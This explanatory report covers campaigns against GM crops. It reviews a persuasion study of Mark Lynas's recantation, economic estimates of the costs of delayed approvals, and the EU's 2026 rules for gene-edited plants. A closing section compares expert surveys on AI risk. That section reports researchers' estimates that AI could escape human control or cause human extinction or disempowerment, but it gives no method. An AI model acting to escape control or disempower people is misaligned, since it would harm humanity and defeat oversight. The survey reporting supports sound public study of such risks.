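In the main analysis of 597 people, both conversion clips raised the rating of his arguments by about 0.28 points compared with the plain clip. Neither made him seem significantly more credible. Each extra point in the argument rating went with a rise of 0.53 in the attitude score, so the estimated effect through argument strength was about 0.15 (0.28 × 0.53), a small effect equal to a fifth of a standard deviation. The longer explanation made no difference.

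Lyons and colleagues suggest that listeners examine arguments more closely when a speaker states an objection and then answers it. This differs from the explanation one might expect, that people trust a speaker who admits a mistake to their own disadvantage.

The evidence is weaker than the 0.15 suggests, because that figure covers only the part of the effect that runs through argument strength. The remaining part was slightly negative for both clips. Adding the published figures gives an overall advantage of about 0.08 for the short conversion clip and 0.13 for the long one. The paper does not test these totals, and with roughly 200 people per clip, either could be due to chance. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Can a Critic Who Becomes a Believer Sway Others?*, a press release from the institute behind the study, therefore overstated the result by announcing that the conversion clips had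 made attitudes more favourable.

The explanation is uncertain too. Viewers gave their opinion of GM food before they rated the arguments, so those who already liked it may have given higher ratings. Every group saw a clip, so the experiment can't show whether Lynas persuaded anyone. Only 19 percent of the viewers considered the issue very or extremely important, so the result is weak evidence about committed opponents.

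Conlin, Kumble and colleagues later studied people who were resisting Covid vaccines. In *Re-Routing Persuasion*, they gave unvaccinated Americans either a conversion story or a one-sided argument for vaccination. The conversion story improved attitudes more than the argument did, but it did not directly reduce resistance to vaccination.

### Whether the organisations changed

The recantations did not change the policies of the large environmental groups. Greenpeace went to court against Golden Rice in 2022, nine years after Lynas's speech and seven after Tindale's interview. When the European Commission proposed lighter rules for many gene-edited plants in 2023, Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth Europe campaigned against them. They call the plants "new GMOs" and want them to have the same safety checks and labelling as older GM crops. The EU has since adopted a two-tier system (Solti and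 Fébel, *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms*, 2026).

Green parties are more divided. Most Green members of the European Parliament voted against the Commission's proposal in February 2024. But in 2020 a group of prominent German Greens had called for looser rules on gene editing, and the programme their party adopted that year supported research into it while keeping strict approval procedures. The German debate was mainly about this newer technique and its possible use in a changing climate, so there is little reason to credit Lynas or Tindale with the shift.

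Lynas had more success outside the old organisations. In 2022 he helped found RePlanet, now called WePlanet, a network of environmental groups that campaigns for gene editing and nuclear power. In January 2024 it published an open letter in which more than 30 Nobel laureates and over a thousand other scientists asked the European Parliament to support the new rules.

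## Estimates of what opposition and delay cost, 2014 to 2026

Mark Lynas and other supporters of GM crops say that the campaigns seriously harmed poor farmers and consumers. Economists have tried to quantify that harm as foregone benefits, the gains people miss because a useful product arrives late or never. Besides the life-years estimate for Golden Rice, there are estimates for cowpea, ordinary rice, maize and cotton, and some for the whole world.

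### How to price a delay

Suppose a new crop would bring a country benefits worth B in total. Economists value a dollar next year slightly less than a dollar today, and r is the yearly discount rate. If the crop arrives d years late, all the benefits also come d years later and are worth only B/(1+r)^d, so the loss is B × (1 − 1/(1+r)^d).

Wesseler, Smart and colleagues (2017), in *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa*, applied this idea to cowpea, a cheap source of protein across West Africa. Caterpillars called pod borers destroy much of the harvest, and a Bt variety kills them. They estimated that Nigerian consumers would lose $18.65 million from a one-year delay and $156.80 million from a ten-year delay, at a discount rate of 4 percent. The figures fit continuous discounting, in which e^(−rd) replaces 1/(1+r)^d. A one-year delay then costs 3.92 percent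 of B, so B is 18.65 ÷ 0.0392, or about $476 million, and a ten-year delay costs 33 percent of B, or $156.8 million. Annual discounting gives almost the same ten-year figure, $157.3 million.

Most of the uncertainty is in B. Wesseler and colleagues assumed that Bt cowpea would raise yields by 12.5 percent and that adoption would reach 40 percent after 20 years. Including farmers' gains raises B to about $713 million. They also counted the value of reducing childhood stunting from poor diets, and concluded that each year's delay would cost Nigeria $33 million to $46 million and cause 100 to 3,000 deaths. The range for deaths is wide because it depends on how many farmers adopt the crop and how far extra calories reduce stunting. In their calculations, Nigerians also eat 25 percent more cowpea, twice the assumed rise in yields.

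Zambrano, Wood-Sichra and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities for Orphan Crops*, estimated the total benefit of the same crop at $336 million, with scenarios ranging from $10 million to $1.1 billion. They expected farmers to get more than three-quarters of the benefit, while Wesseler and colleagues estimated that consumers would get two-thirds. The split depends largely on how strongly each team assumed farmers and consumers respond to prices.

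Developers had hoped to give farmers Bt cowpea in 2017, but Nigeria did not register it until December 2019, and farmers first planted it in June 2021. The four-year delay cost an estimated $125 million to $176 million, by Wesseler and colleagues' method. *Genetically modified crops in Africa*, a 2026 review, reports that the variety has since raised yields and greatly reduced pesticide use.

### Bt rice in China

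In October 2009 China's agriculture ministry certified two lines of Bt rice as safe, but ten years later farmers still could not grow them commercially. *The Cost of Postponement of Bt Rice Commercialization in China* (Jin, Drabik and colleagues, 2019) estimates the loss at $12 billion a year. At a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits from 2009 onwards were worth $372 billion, or $268 billion without the first ten years. The difference of $104 billion is equivalent to losing about $12 billion a year for ten years at that discount rate.

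This result depends heavily on the assumption that Bt rice makes China's rice harvest 20 percent cheaper to produce. The 2011 harvest was worth about $75 billion, so that is a saving of $15 billion. Only about 55 percent of the rice in the model is Bt, so the saving on that rice has to be about 36 percent. Jin and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Bt rice was 15 percent more productive, which would give less than half that saving. They also assume that adoption reaches its ceiling within about three years and that other countries agree to trade in the rice. They allow for pests becoming resistant, which gradually reduces the benefit.

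### What farmers gained where the crops were legal

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies of soybean, maize and cotton. On average, GM varieties raised yields by 22 percent and farmers' profits by 68 percent, and cut pesticide use by 37 percent. The reduction in pesticide use came from Bt crops. Herbicide-tolerant crops raised yields by 9 percent but did not reduce the quantity of pesticide, and their effect on profits was too variable to be statistically significant.

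Klümper and Qaim found no sign that industry funding inflated the reported yields, but studies in peer-reviewed journals reported yield gains 12 percentage points higher than other studies did. They suspect that campaign groups' reports understated the gains. Journals may also prefer striking results, and many studies lacked the data needed to test for this.

Farmers who choose GM seed may also be richer or more skilled than their neighbours, which can distort comparisons between them. A trial in Bangladesh avoided this problem by choosing at random which farmers to encourage to grow Bt eggplant. *Environmental Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Noack, Engist and colleagues, 2024) reports that yields rose by 50 percent and pesticide costs fell by 40 percent. This is good evidence that a ban can be costly for small farmers, at least where pests are severe. The Philippine court has blocked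 Bt eggplant, among other crops.

Brookes (2026), of the consultancy PG Economics, estimates in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024* that farmers who used GM crops gained a total of $384.9 billion, or about $106 per hectare. The figure does not measure what farmers elsewhere lost.

### The worldwide cost of bans

Hansen and Wingender (2023), in *National and Global Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, tried to estimate that loss from the yields of 60 crops in 120 countries between 1986 and 2019. Maize yields could rise after a country allows GM maize because farming improved in that country or because maize improved everywhere. They therefore compared the change in maize yields with changes in the yields of the country's other crops, and of maize in countries that banned the GM version.

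Ten years after approval, average yields of the GM crops were about 40 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. The effect was largest in poor, warm countries, where pests and weeds do the most damage. Hansen and Wingender estimated that GM maize could raise India's maize yields by 64 percent, but in countries like the United States they found higher yields only for cotton. They calculated that GM crops added $39 billion to the value of world farm output in 2019, and that lifting every ban ten years earlier would have added another $69 billion. African countries would have gained the most.

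The $69 billion is the value of the extra crops at existing prices, without subtracting what farmers would pay for seed. The estimate assumes that countries with bans would have done as well as countries with similar incomes and climates that allowed the crops. Noack and colleagues add that larger harvests in countries growing GM crops lower world prices, which may lead farmers elsewhere to invest less and harvest less. Comparing countries that grow GM crops with those that don't would then exaggerate the benefit of the seed.

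*The General Equilibrium Effect of Genetically Modified Crops and Trade Policies* (Barbosa, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer model in which farmers choose their crops and supplies, and prices adjust. In this model, GM technology raises the world's potential maize yields by about 40 percent, but actual maize output by only 1.2 percent. Crop prices fall by 1.3 percent and total consumption of farm products rises by 0.3 percent. These preliminary results leave out animal feed, a major use of maize and soya, and Barbosa and colleagues have not yet modelled the bans. Even so, the results show why higher yields in a field do not bring an equal increase in a country's food supply.

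### Europe's carbon emissions

In 2022 Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Matin Qaim estimated that Europe could have cut greenhouse gas emissions by 33 million tonnes a year, or 7.5 percent of the EU's agricultural emissions, by growing GM crops as widely as the United States did. Breakthrough Institute's *The Environmental Case for Genetically Engineered Crops* attributes the saving to larger European harvests, which would let farmers elsewhere use less land. The calculation assumes that every extra tonne grown in Europe replaces a tonne grown elsewhere, which probably overstates the saving. The researchers think other countries would follow Europe in adopting GM crops, which would increase the saving.

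The assumed yield gains are a bigger problem. Kovak and her colleagues used the averages for industrialised countries, which were 9.7 percent for insect resistance and 6.5 percent for herbicide tolerance. Maize and rapeseed account for 30 of the 33 million tonnes, but Hansen and Wingender found no yield gain for either crop in countries like the United States. Parts of southern Europe are warmer and have more corn borers, so some saving is plausible, but it is probably much less than 33 million tonnes.

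Huang and You (2024), in *The Unexpected Impact of Genetically Modified Crops on Global Carbon Emissions*, compared 145 countries and found instead that adopting GM crops raised agricultural emissions by 7.4 percent. They argue that the crops made poorer land worth farming, and that this land needed more fertiliser and energy. But Hansen and Wingender found that only soybean land expanded after approval, continuing an earlier trend that owed much to Chinese demand. Huang and You may also have counted emissions as an increase when trade had only moved them from one country to another. Neither study is enough to establish whether Europe's refusal of GM crops helped or harmed the climate.

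### Resistant pests, weedkillers and the researchers' interests

Most of these estimates count little or none of the damage GM crops have done. Noack and colleagues report that corn rootworm, a serious American pest, has evolved resistance to Bt maize. As weeds became resistant to glyphosate, companies introduced crops that also tolerate dicamba, a weedkiller that can drift and damage neighbouring fields. The overall toxicity of the pesticides used on American GM crops fell at first, then rose.

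The effects on health also depend on the crop, which a single figure for the cost of opposing GM crops hides. In Brazil, researchers linked the spread of herbicide-tolerant soybeans to more glyphosate in rivers and higher infant mortality downstream. In India, researchers credited Bt cotton with preventing millions of cases of insecticide poisoning a year. Banning the soybeans might therefore have saved lives, while banning the cotton would have led to more deaths.

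The estimates are also less independent than they appear. Justus Wesseler co-wrote those for Golden Rice, African crops and Chinese rice. Matin Qaim co-wrote the review of 147 studies and the estimate of European emissions, although he also contributed to Noack's more critical review. The Gates Foundation and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) funded Zambrano and colleagues' work, and USAID had also helped develop the Nigerian cowpea. Hansen and Wingender had a Danish public grant. These connections are a reason to check the assumptions, though they do not show that any figure is wrong.

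### How much of the loss campaigners caused

An estimate of the losses from a delay does not show who caused it, and some of the delays that Wesseler and colleagues counted may have had little to do with opposition. They wrote that Uganda could have introduced a disease-resistant banana in 2007 and saved 500 to 5,500 lives over the next decade. But field trials of that banana began only in 2007, and the experts they contacted could not tell them what had become of it. As with Golden Rice, the calculation assumes that an unfinished plant was ready for farmers.

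Kenyan researchers had hoped to release Bt maize in 2006. The government banned GM crops in 2012, citing health concerns, so the ban cannot explain the first six years of delay. Ugandan regulators refused field trials of Bt cotton and maize after an application in 2000, partly because the country had no biosafety policy. Ghanaian scientists stopped work on GM sweet potato, rice and cotton because they ran out of funds, according to *The evolution of media reportage on GMOs in Ghana*.

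Public opposition better explains delays where scientists had finished the crop and regulators had found it safe. Jin and colleagues blame China's delay over Bt rice largely on low public acceptance, though they do not show how much of that came from campaigners. Policy even more clearly caused a loss in Romania, where farmers were planting 80 percent of their soybean land with a herbicide-tolerant variety by 2006 but had to stop when the country joined the EU in 2007.

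European opposition affected other countries through trade. Mexico allowed GM soybeans in 2012 and then withdrew permission because honey producers feared losing sales to the EU. Hansen and Wingender attribute the bans mainly to public opposition, which they say campaign groups organised, but they also stress the mad cow disease scandal and Europe's slow approval procedure.

They cite a comparison from South America that shows how these causes worked together. Bolivia and Colombia let risk assessments and field trials run at the same time, and approved GM crops before opposition spread from Europe. Peru required one after the other, and by the time a decision was due, opponents were strong enough to block approval. Peru might have approved the crops if the procedure had been faster or the opposition weaker, so each cause can account for the whole loss, and dividing the loss into percentages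 would be misleading. Choices' *Public Concerns, Farm-Level Performance, and the GM Crop Debate* likewise attributes countries' different rules to a combination of regulatory design, public concern and political resistance.

Wesseler and colleagues calculated that a government could reasonably wait if it expected a crop to cause harm worth about two-thirds of its benefits, because waiting might bring better information. Opponents could therefore often win a delay by raising new doubts shortly before a decision, without having to persuade ministers that the crop would do more harm than good.

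Campaigners probably bear much of the responsibility for lost cultivation in Europe and for bans elsewhere that protected exports to Europe. Their share is smaller, or at least much harder to establish, where crops were unfinished or projects ran out of money. No study supports attributing the whole $69 billion to them.

### What the campaigns gained

The campaigns also had benefits, which none of these estimates subtracts from the cost. European shoppers got labels, companies had to monitor crops after approval, and public money paid for the British wildlife trials and for independent feeding trials. Such trials are useful even when they find no harm, as was the case with the feeding trials, because people who distrust the companies can check the results.

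Labels may even help GM crops. Jin and colleagues recommend that China approve Bt rice and require labels on it, citing the fall in opposition in Vermont. In Europe, though, labelling helped keep GM food off the shelves.

The critical review *Deficiencies in the Risk Assessment of Genetically Engineered Bt Cowpea* objects that parts of the Nigerian safety data were confidential. Outsiders cannot check those parts, so the demand for openness is reasonable even if the cowpea is safe. Regulators could have published more data without delaying the crop for years.

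### Whether costly approval favoured large companies

The strict rules that campaigners helped bring about may have strengthened the few corporations they often criticize for controlling the seed supply. Noack and colleagues cite an estimate that regulation costs a developer more than $40 million for each new GM trait, which is more than most public institutes and small companies can afford. Developers have made plants that resist drought, heat or fungal disease, but few of these plants have reached farmers. In 2020 four companies controlled more than half of the world's seed sales.

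It is harder to show that regulation caused this concentration. Patents and mergers also helped companies grow in the United States, where campaigners had much less influence on the rules. Companies also had their own reasons to keep putting insect resistance and herbicide tolerance into widely planted crops. A drought-tolerant crop for poor farmers would have attracted less investment even if approval had been free.

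Public institutions have managed to release some GM crops. Bangladesh has Bt eggplant, Indian universities have developed Bt cotton whose seed farmers can replant, and public researchers helped produce Nigeria's cowpea. Zambrano and colleagues found that the cost of meeting the rules was unlikely to reduce the returns on such projects much, though a public institute with a small budget might still be unable to afford it. Delay reduced returns more. In their model of a disease-resistant cassava for Uganda, five extra years of research and regulation cut the annual rate of return from 98 to 36 percent. These returns exclude what international partners had already spent on developing the plants, which makes the projects look cheaper than they were.

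## Looser European rules for gene-edited plants, 2018 to 2026

In June 2026 the EU adopted the European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). This regulation exempts many gene-edited plants from the rules on GM crops, removing much of the cost of getting them approved. The legal blog Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls it the most radical change to those rules in three decades. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and much of the organic sector opposed the regulation but failed to stop it this time.

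### How gene editing works

Gene editing changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, whereas a gene gun inserts new DNA at random. The best-known tool is CRISPR/Cas, which Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in 2012. It uses a strand of RNA, a molecule similar to DNA, to guide a cutting protein to the matching sequence in the plant's DNA. When the cell repairs the cut, it often loses or gains a few DNA letters, which can switch a gene off. A breeder can also supply a template with a particular change for the cell to copy.

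Breeders often insert bacterial genes for the cutting tool, then cross the plant and pick offspring that have the edit but not the bacterial genes. The finished plant may therefore contain no foreign DNA.

Doudna has compared CRISPR to a surgeon's scalpel, and others have compared older methods to a blacksmith's hammer, according to Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*. The comparison slightly overstates CRISPR's precision, because CRISPR sometimes cuts similar sequences elsewhere in the genome. But the radiation and chemicals that breeders have used for decades cause many more mutations, at random locations.

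### The court ruling of July 2018

European law had exempted that older kind of mutagenesis from the GM rules since 1990. The French farmers' union Confédération Paysanne and other groups went to court to argue that the exemption should not cover newer techniques. On 25 July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice agreed. It reasoned that lawmakers had exempted mutagenesis because of its long safety record, which techniques that had mostly appeared after the 2001 directive lacked. The court also thought the newer techniques' risks might resemble those of adding foreign genes.

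This was a reasonable reading of the directive. Oddly, though, it let breeders sell a plant under ordinary seed law if they had found a useful mutation by irradiating thousands of seeds, but required full GM approval if they had made the same mutation with CRISPR. Inspectors could not reliably enforce the difference, because no laboratory test can show how identical DNA sequences came about.

National governments asked the European Commission for a study, which it published in April 2021. The Commission concluded that the GM rules were unfit for many gene-edited plants and could require more testing than the risks justified. On 5 July 2023 it proposed a new law.

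### The votes of 2024 to 2026

Parliament accepted the main idea in 2024 but wanted food labels and a ban on seed patents, according to *NGT vote* (2026), a statement by Arche Noah, an Austrian group that preserves traditional seed varieties. Governments were divided, and by early 2025 patents were the main unresolved issue, according to a Council of the EU paper. On 3 December 2025, negotiators for Parliament, the governments and the Commission reached a deal that included neither the food labels nor the patent ban.

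The governments adopted the text on 21 April 2026. The Council of the EU's *Draft minutes* (2026) record that Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia voted against, while Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained. That left 18 in favour, the same number that had backed the deal in December. Those 18 represented about 66 percent of the EU's population, according to Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028*. The law needed 65 percent, so it would have failed if a country the size of Portugal had also abstained.

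Parliament considered the text on 17 June. *EU Adopts NGT Law* (Royère-Koonings, 2026), a trade press article, reported that it passed by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions. The Council of the EU's official note, *Adoption of legislative acts following the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), gives no vote count but records that Parliament's president declared the governments' text approved without amendments. At second reading, a text passes unless a majority of all members votes to reject or amend it, so the law did not need 431 votes in favour. The note does not show which question the members in the reported count were voting on.

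Socialist, Green and left-wing members sought to reopen the deal, but Parliament rejected their amendments. One amendment that would have required developers to submit more information received 269 votes, about 90 short of the majority it needed, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, a compilation of voting records.

The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 26 June and entered into force on 16 July. It applies from 17 July 2028, and until then edited plants remain under the old rules.

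### The test for category 1

The regulation covers plants made by editing their own DNA or by adding DNA from the "breeders' gene pool", which means the same species or others that breeders can cross with it. It divides them into two categories. A category 1 plant has to meet these conditions:

- Each edit may replace or insert no more than 20 DNA letters, but may delete any number.
- There may be no more than three such edits in any stretch of DNA that codes for a protein.
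- Longer pieces of DNA must come from the breeders' gene pool. They may not interrupt one of the plant's own genes, unless the resulting combination already exists in that pool.
- The total may not exceed 20 changes per set of chromosomes. Bread wheat has six sets, so on a literal reading it could have 120.
- The breeder must not have intended to make the plant tolerate a weedkiller or produce a known insecticide.

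Category 1 plants don't need the safety assessment required for GM organisms. Before a field trial, a national authority has 30 working days to check the plant against the list. Other governments and the Commission then have 20 days to object, and the Commission settles any objection. Governments can advise the Commission on its decision but can't block it, so for these plants they have lost the power they used in 1999 to stop approvals.

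General food law still applies. The Commission can take emergency measures against a dangerous food, and a category 1 food needs a risk assessment if its composition has changed enough to affect its nutritional value or its level of undesirable substances.

All other edited plants fall into category 2 and stay under the GM rules, though some requirements are lighter. Developers may need to supply less data, regulators can waive monitoring after approval, and a renewed authorisation normally has no time limit. Plants with useful traits such as disease resistance can get a faster assessment, but herbicide-tolerant plants cannot.

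| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Plants with genes from species they cannot cross with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment as a GM plant | No | Yes, adapted to the plant | Yes |
| GM label on food | No | Yes | Yes |
| Label on seed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Governments may ban growing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Allowed in organic farming | No | No | No |

The looser rules still depend partly on how a plant was made, although supporters describe them as a move from process-based to product-based regulation. If a breeder makes a mutation with CRISPR, the seed needs a label and organic farmers may not use it, but neither rule applies if the same mutation arises by chance.

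The patent rules mostly require disclosure. A developer must declare any known patents on a category 1 plant, and a public database will list them. The Commission must oversee a voluntary code of conduct on licensing. A year after the first products reach the market, it must study how patents affect farmers and breeders, and it may then propose compulsory rules.

### The arguments over safety, labels and patents

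Many plant scientists argue that a gene-edited plant that could have arisen in nature or by ordinary breeding should face the same rules as one that did. Regnault-Roger and colleagues, who are affiliated with agricultural and university institutions in France and Italy, regret that the reform leaves out animals and microorganisms. A minority of scientists disagree that the rules should be the same. The Slovak Academy of Sciences backed the regulation, and the European Network of Scientists for Social and Environmental Responsibility (ENSSER) replied in *Slovak Academy of Science ignores science to support NGT Regulation* that no scientific argument supported it. ENSSER had earlier denied that there was a consensus on GM food.

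Hungary made the more specific objection that the law sorts plants by the type, size and number of changes without considering what the changes do. The criticism is fair, because deleting one gene can alter a plant more than 20 small edits elsewhere. But a natural mutation can do the same, and regulators do not assess ordinary new varieties for such effects. The limits measure how closely a plant resembles the products of conventional breeding, which is only indirect evidence of safety.

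Seed companies, by contrast, think the limits are too strict. Seed World's *EU NGT Regulation* says the 20-letter threshold may leave the easier route "rather narrow". But *Szakmai szervezetek jogi fellépést sürgetnek az új uniós génkezelési technikákkal szemben* (Ancsy, 2026) reports that Hungarian campaigners cite an analysis in which 94 percent of the plants concerned could qualify for that route. No one will know who is right until breeders begin to apply.

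Friends of the Earth Europe's *New GMOs* (2026) said Parliament had excluded the new plants from all types of safety checks, traceability and labelling. This overstates the change, since category 2 keeps all three and category 1 seed is labelled. However, the complaint about labels is accurate for the food that shoppers buy. Supporters answer that no test could confirm such a label, but the EU already requires labels on refined oil from GM soya, which no test can reliably identify either. Companies can rely on paperwork instead, although inspectors would find fraud harder to prove.

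Organic farmers are not allowed to use category 1 plants, but food and animal feed made from them will carry no label. Austria warned that this could greatly increase farmers' costs. The regulation partly protects farmers by not treating accidental traces as a breach of the organic rules.

Many breeders and organic farmers are most worried about patents. A breeder can normally use a competitor's variety to develop a new one, but a patent on a trait can prevent the breeder from selling the new variety. Small companies may not be able to afford a licence or a lawsuit. These objections would remain even if everyone accepted that the plants were safe, and a voluntary code does only a little to address them.

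### The court cases

Slovakia and a group of German organic breeders have each sued Parliament and the Council, as GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reported in September 2026. Prime Minister Robert Fico had announced the Slovak case, saying of the plants that "we don't know what it could do to people", according to TASR's *PM Fico*.

SAFE (2026), a consumer group that supports Slovakia, says the new regulation contradicts the court's 2018 ruling. This argument is weak on its own, because the court was interpreting the old directive, and lawmakers are free to replace a directive. Slovakia has a better chance if it can show that the regulation breaks an international agreement or the EU's treaties, which include the precautionary principle. Austria has said that dropping the risk assessment violates one such agreement, the Cartagena Protocol.

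As private parties, the breeders must also show that the law affects them directly and individually, which a government would not have to do. Gerd Winter, a lawyer for the breeders, admits this is a problem, according to GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*.

### Why the campaigns lost this time

Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which promised in June 1999 to suspend approvals of GM crops, all voted for the new regulation. Seven other governments had refused in 1999 to authorise any without proof of safety. Of those seven, only Austria voted against the regulation, while Belgium and Germany abstained. The other five countries that voted against it all joined the EU in 2004 or later.

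Trade probably gave governments the strongest practical reason to change the rules. The United States, Brazil and several Asian countries already exempt many edited plants from strict GM rules, according to AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules*. In 1999 a laboratory could identify GM soya in a shipment, so Europe could enforce its refusal. But a laboratory can't tell an edited plant from a natural mutant if their DNA looks the same. Keeping the old rules would have held back European breeders without reliably keeping such plants out.

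Farmers also had more to gain. American GM soya had offered them little except cheap feed, but breeders now promised disease-resistant and drought-tolerant varieties of crops that Europeans grow. Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farmers and their cooperatives, supported the law, as did a coalition of 30 groups from across the food chain. The split between seed companies and the supermarkets and food manufacturers was smaller in 2026 than in 1999, though some food processors and traders have joined the German lawsuit.

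Supporters could present the law as environmental policy because gene-edited crops might tolerate drought and need less pesticide, and some environmental groups now agreed with them. Petre (2026) made this case in *Parliament gives final green light to new genomic techniques legislation*, a statement from the liberal group in Parliament. Opponents call the promised benefits speculative, which is a reasonable objection for drought tolerance because it usually depends on many genes. But the law's exclusions made the promise easier to believe. Category 1 excludes plants designed to tolerate weedkiller, and one of the best-founded complaints about the first GM crops was that they were designed to sell more of it.

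It is less clear how much public opinion changed. The surveys that seem to show a steep fall in worry about GM food used different questions. Campaigners also had no recent food scare comparable to mad cow disease. No edited food had arrived unannounced in European shops, so there was nothing for shoppers to boycott or supermarkets to withdraw. This could change after July 2028, when companies can start selling unlabelled food from category 1 plants.

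The campaign group GMWatch, in its *Review 606*, links the industry's gains to the Brexit vote and the rise of the far right. Brexit helps explain why Britain loosened its rules before the EU did, but it also removed from the EU's votes a government that had refused to join the 1999 declarations. The far right was divided over the amendment about developers' information. Members of Patriots for Europe voted 61 to 17 against it, while those of the smaller Europe of Sovereign Nations voted 22 to 2 in favour. The amendment failed mainly because the centre-right opposed it by 143 to 9 and the liberals by 59 to 11.

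The campaigns still had some influence on the law. Royère-Koonings credits the organic sector with securing the ban on edited plants in organic farming and the labels on seed. Opponents also seem to have come close to stopping the law, since only a narrow majority of governments supported it.

### The rules for plants with foreign genes

The older rules that campaigners won still apply to plants with genes from species they could not cross with, such as MON 810 maize and Golden Rice. Developers of these crops need authorisation, food made from them needs a label, and governments can forbid farmers to grow them. GMWatch acknowledges that the industry has failed to remove these restrictions.

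The regulation's preamble justifies keeping the old rules for plants with foreign genes by saying that such plants "might bear specific risks" from the added gene. This fits poorly with the findings of the Commission's own research programme, which concluded in 2010 that GM organisms were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred plants. An added gene can introduce a new protein that needs testing, but so can a gene from a wild relative, which the new law may allow without a GM safety assessment. The preamble also says that nothing indicates the old rules currently need to change. Developers of plants with foreign genes therefore still face most of the costs and political obstacles that have kept such crops out of European fields since the late 1990s.

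## How expert opinion on AI risk compares, 2023 to 2026

Opponents of GM food disputed a conclusion that the major expert reviews shared. Campaigners who want to slow, pause or regulate advanced AI are in a different position, because most AI researchers do not think the danger is imaginary. But researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, and someone who believes AI is dangerous need not support a pause. How much expert support a campaigner has therefore depends on whether they claim that the risk is serious enough to deserve attention, that a catastrophe is likely, or that developers should stop for a while.

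### The surveys of 2023 and 2024

For the paper *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conducted a survey in October 2023 of people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. They wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15 percent. Each participant answered one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They also asked participants to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 percent probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

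| Outcome | Number who answered | Median estimate | Share who gave it at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because people cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the first row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The mean answer to the question in the top row was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was far above the median because a minority gave very high figures.

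These estimates are rough. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet its median estimate was higher. Different people answered the two questions, so chance may explain the difference. The forecasts of timing were harder to reconcile. As a group, the researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

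*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey emailed in June and July 2024 to 99,516 people who had published AI papers. It received 4,260 usable responses, or 4.3 percent. (The paper's own response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey.) Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories. About 3 percent named existential risk and 4 percent named alignment and control, the problem of keeping AI systems to human goals. The most common worry, malicious use, was named by 11 percent.

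Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by the survey team, answers "Our survey suggests not". This conclusion goes too far, because a researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

Critics say the 2023 survey was biased the other way. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, objecting that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given the subject little thought also gave a median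 of 5 percent. This is good evidence that worried researchers did not dominate the sample, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's complaint that asking about extinction makes it seem more plausible.

Both surveys are also old for such a fast-moving field. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that even the 2024 responses came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

### Whether the risk is serious

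Expert support is strongest for the claim that the risk deserves serious attention. In 2023, 58 percent of surveyed researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, and 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. That May, hundreds of AI scientists and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement included no estimate of the risk and no call for a pause, which made it easier for people who disagreed on those points to sign.

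*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after surveying 272 international experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. With practical safeguards, five still did. But a catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. The study supports concern about large disasters but provides little evidence about extinction.

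The nearest equivalent to the National Academies' review of GM crops is the International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by Bengio. In the second edition, published in February 2026, the experts found that AI abilities were improving quickly but unevenly, and that tests before release did not reliably predict how a system would behave in use. They held that systems at the time could not yet permanently escape human control, but disagreed about how likely later systems were to do so. They made no policy recommendations.

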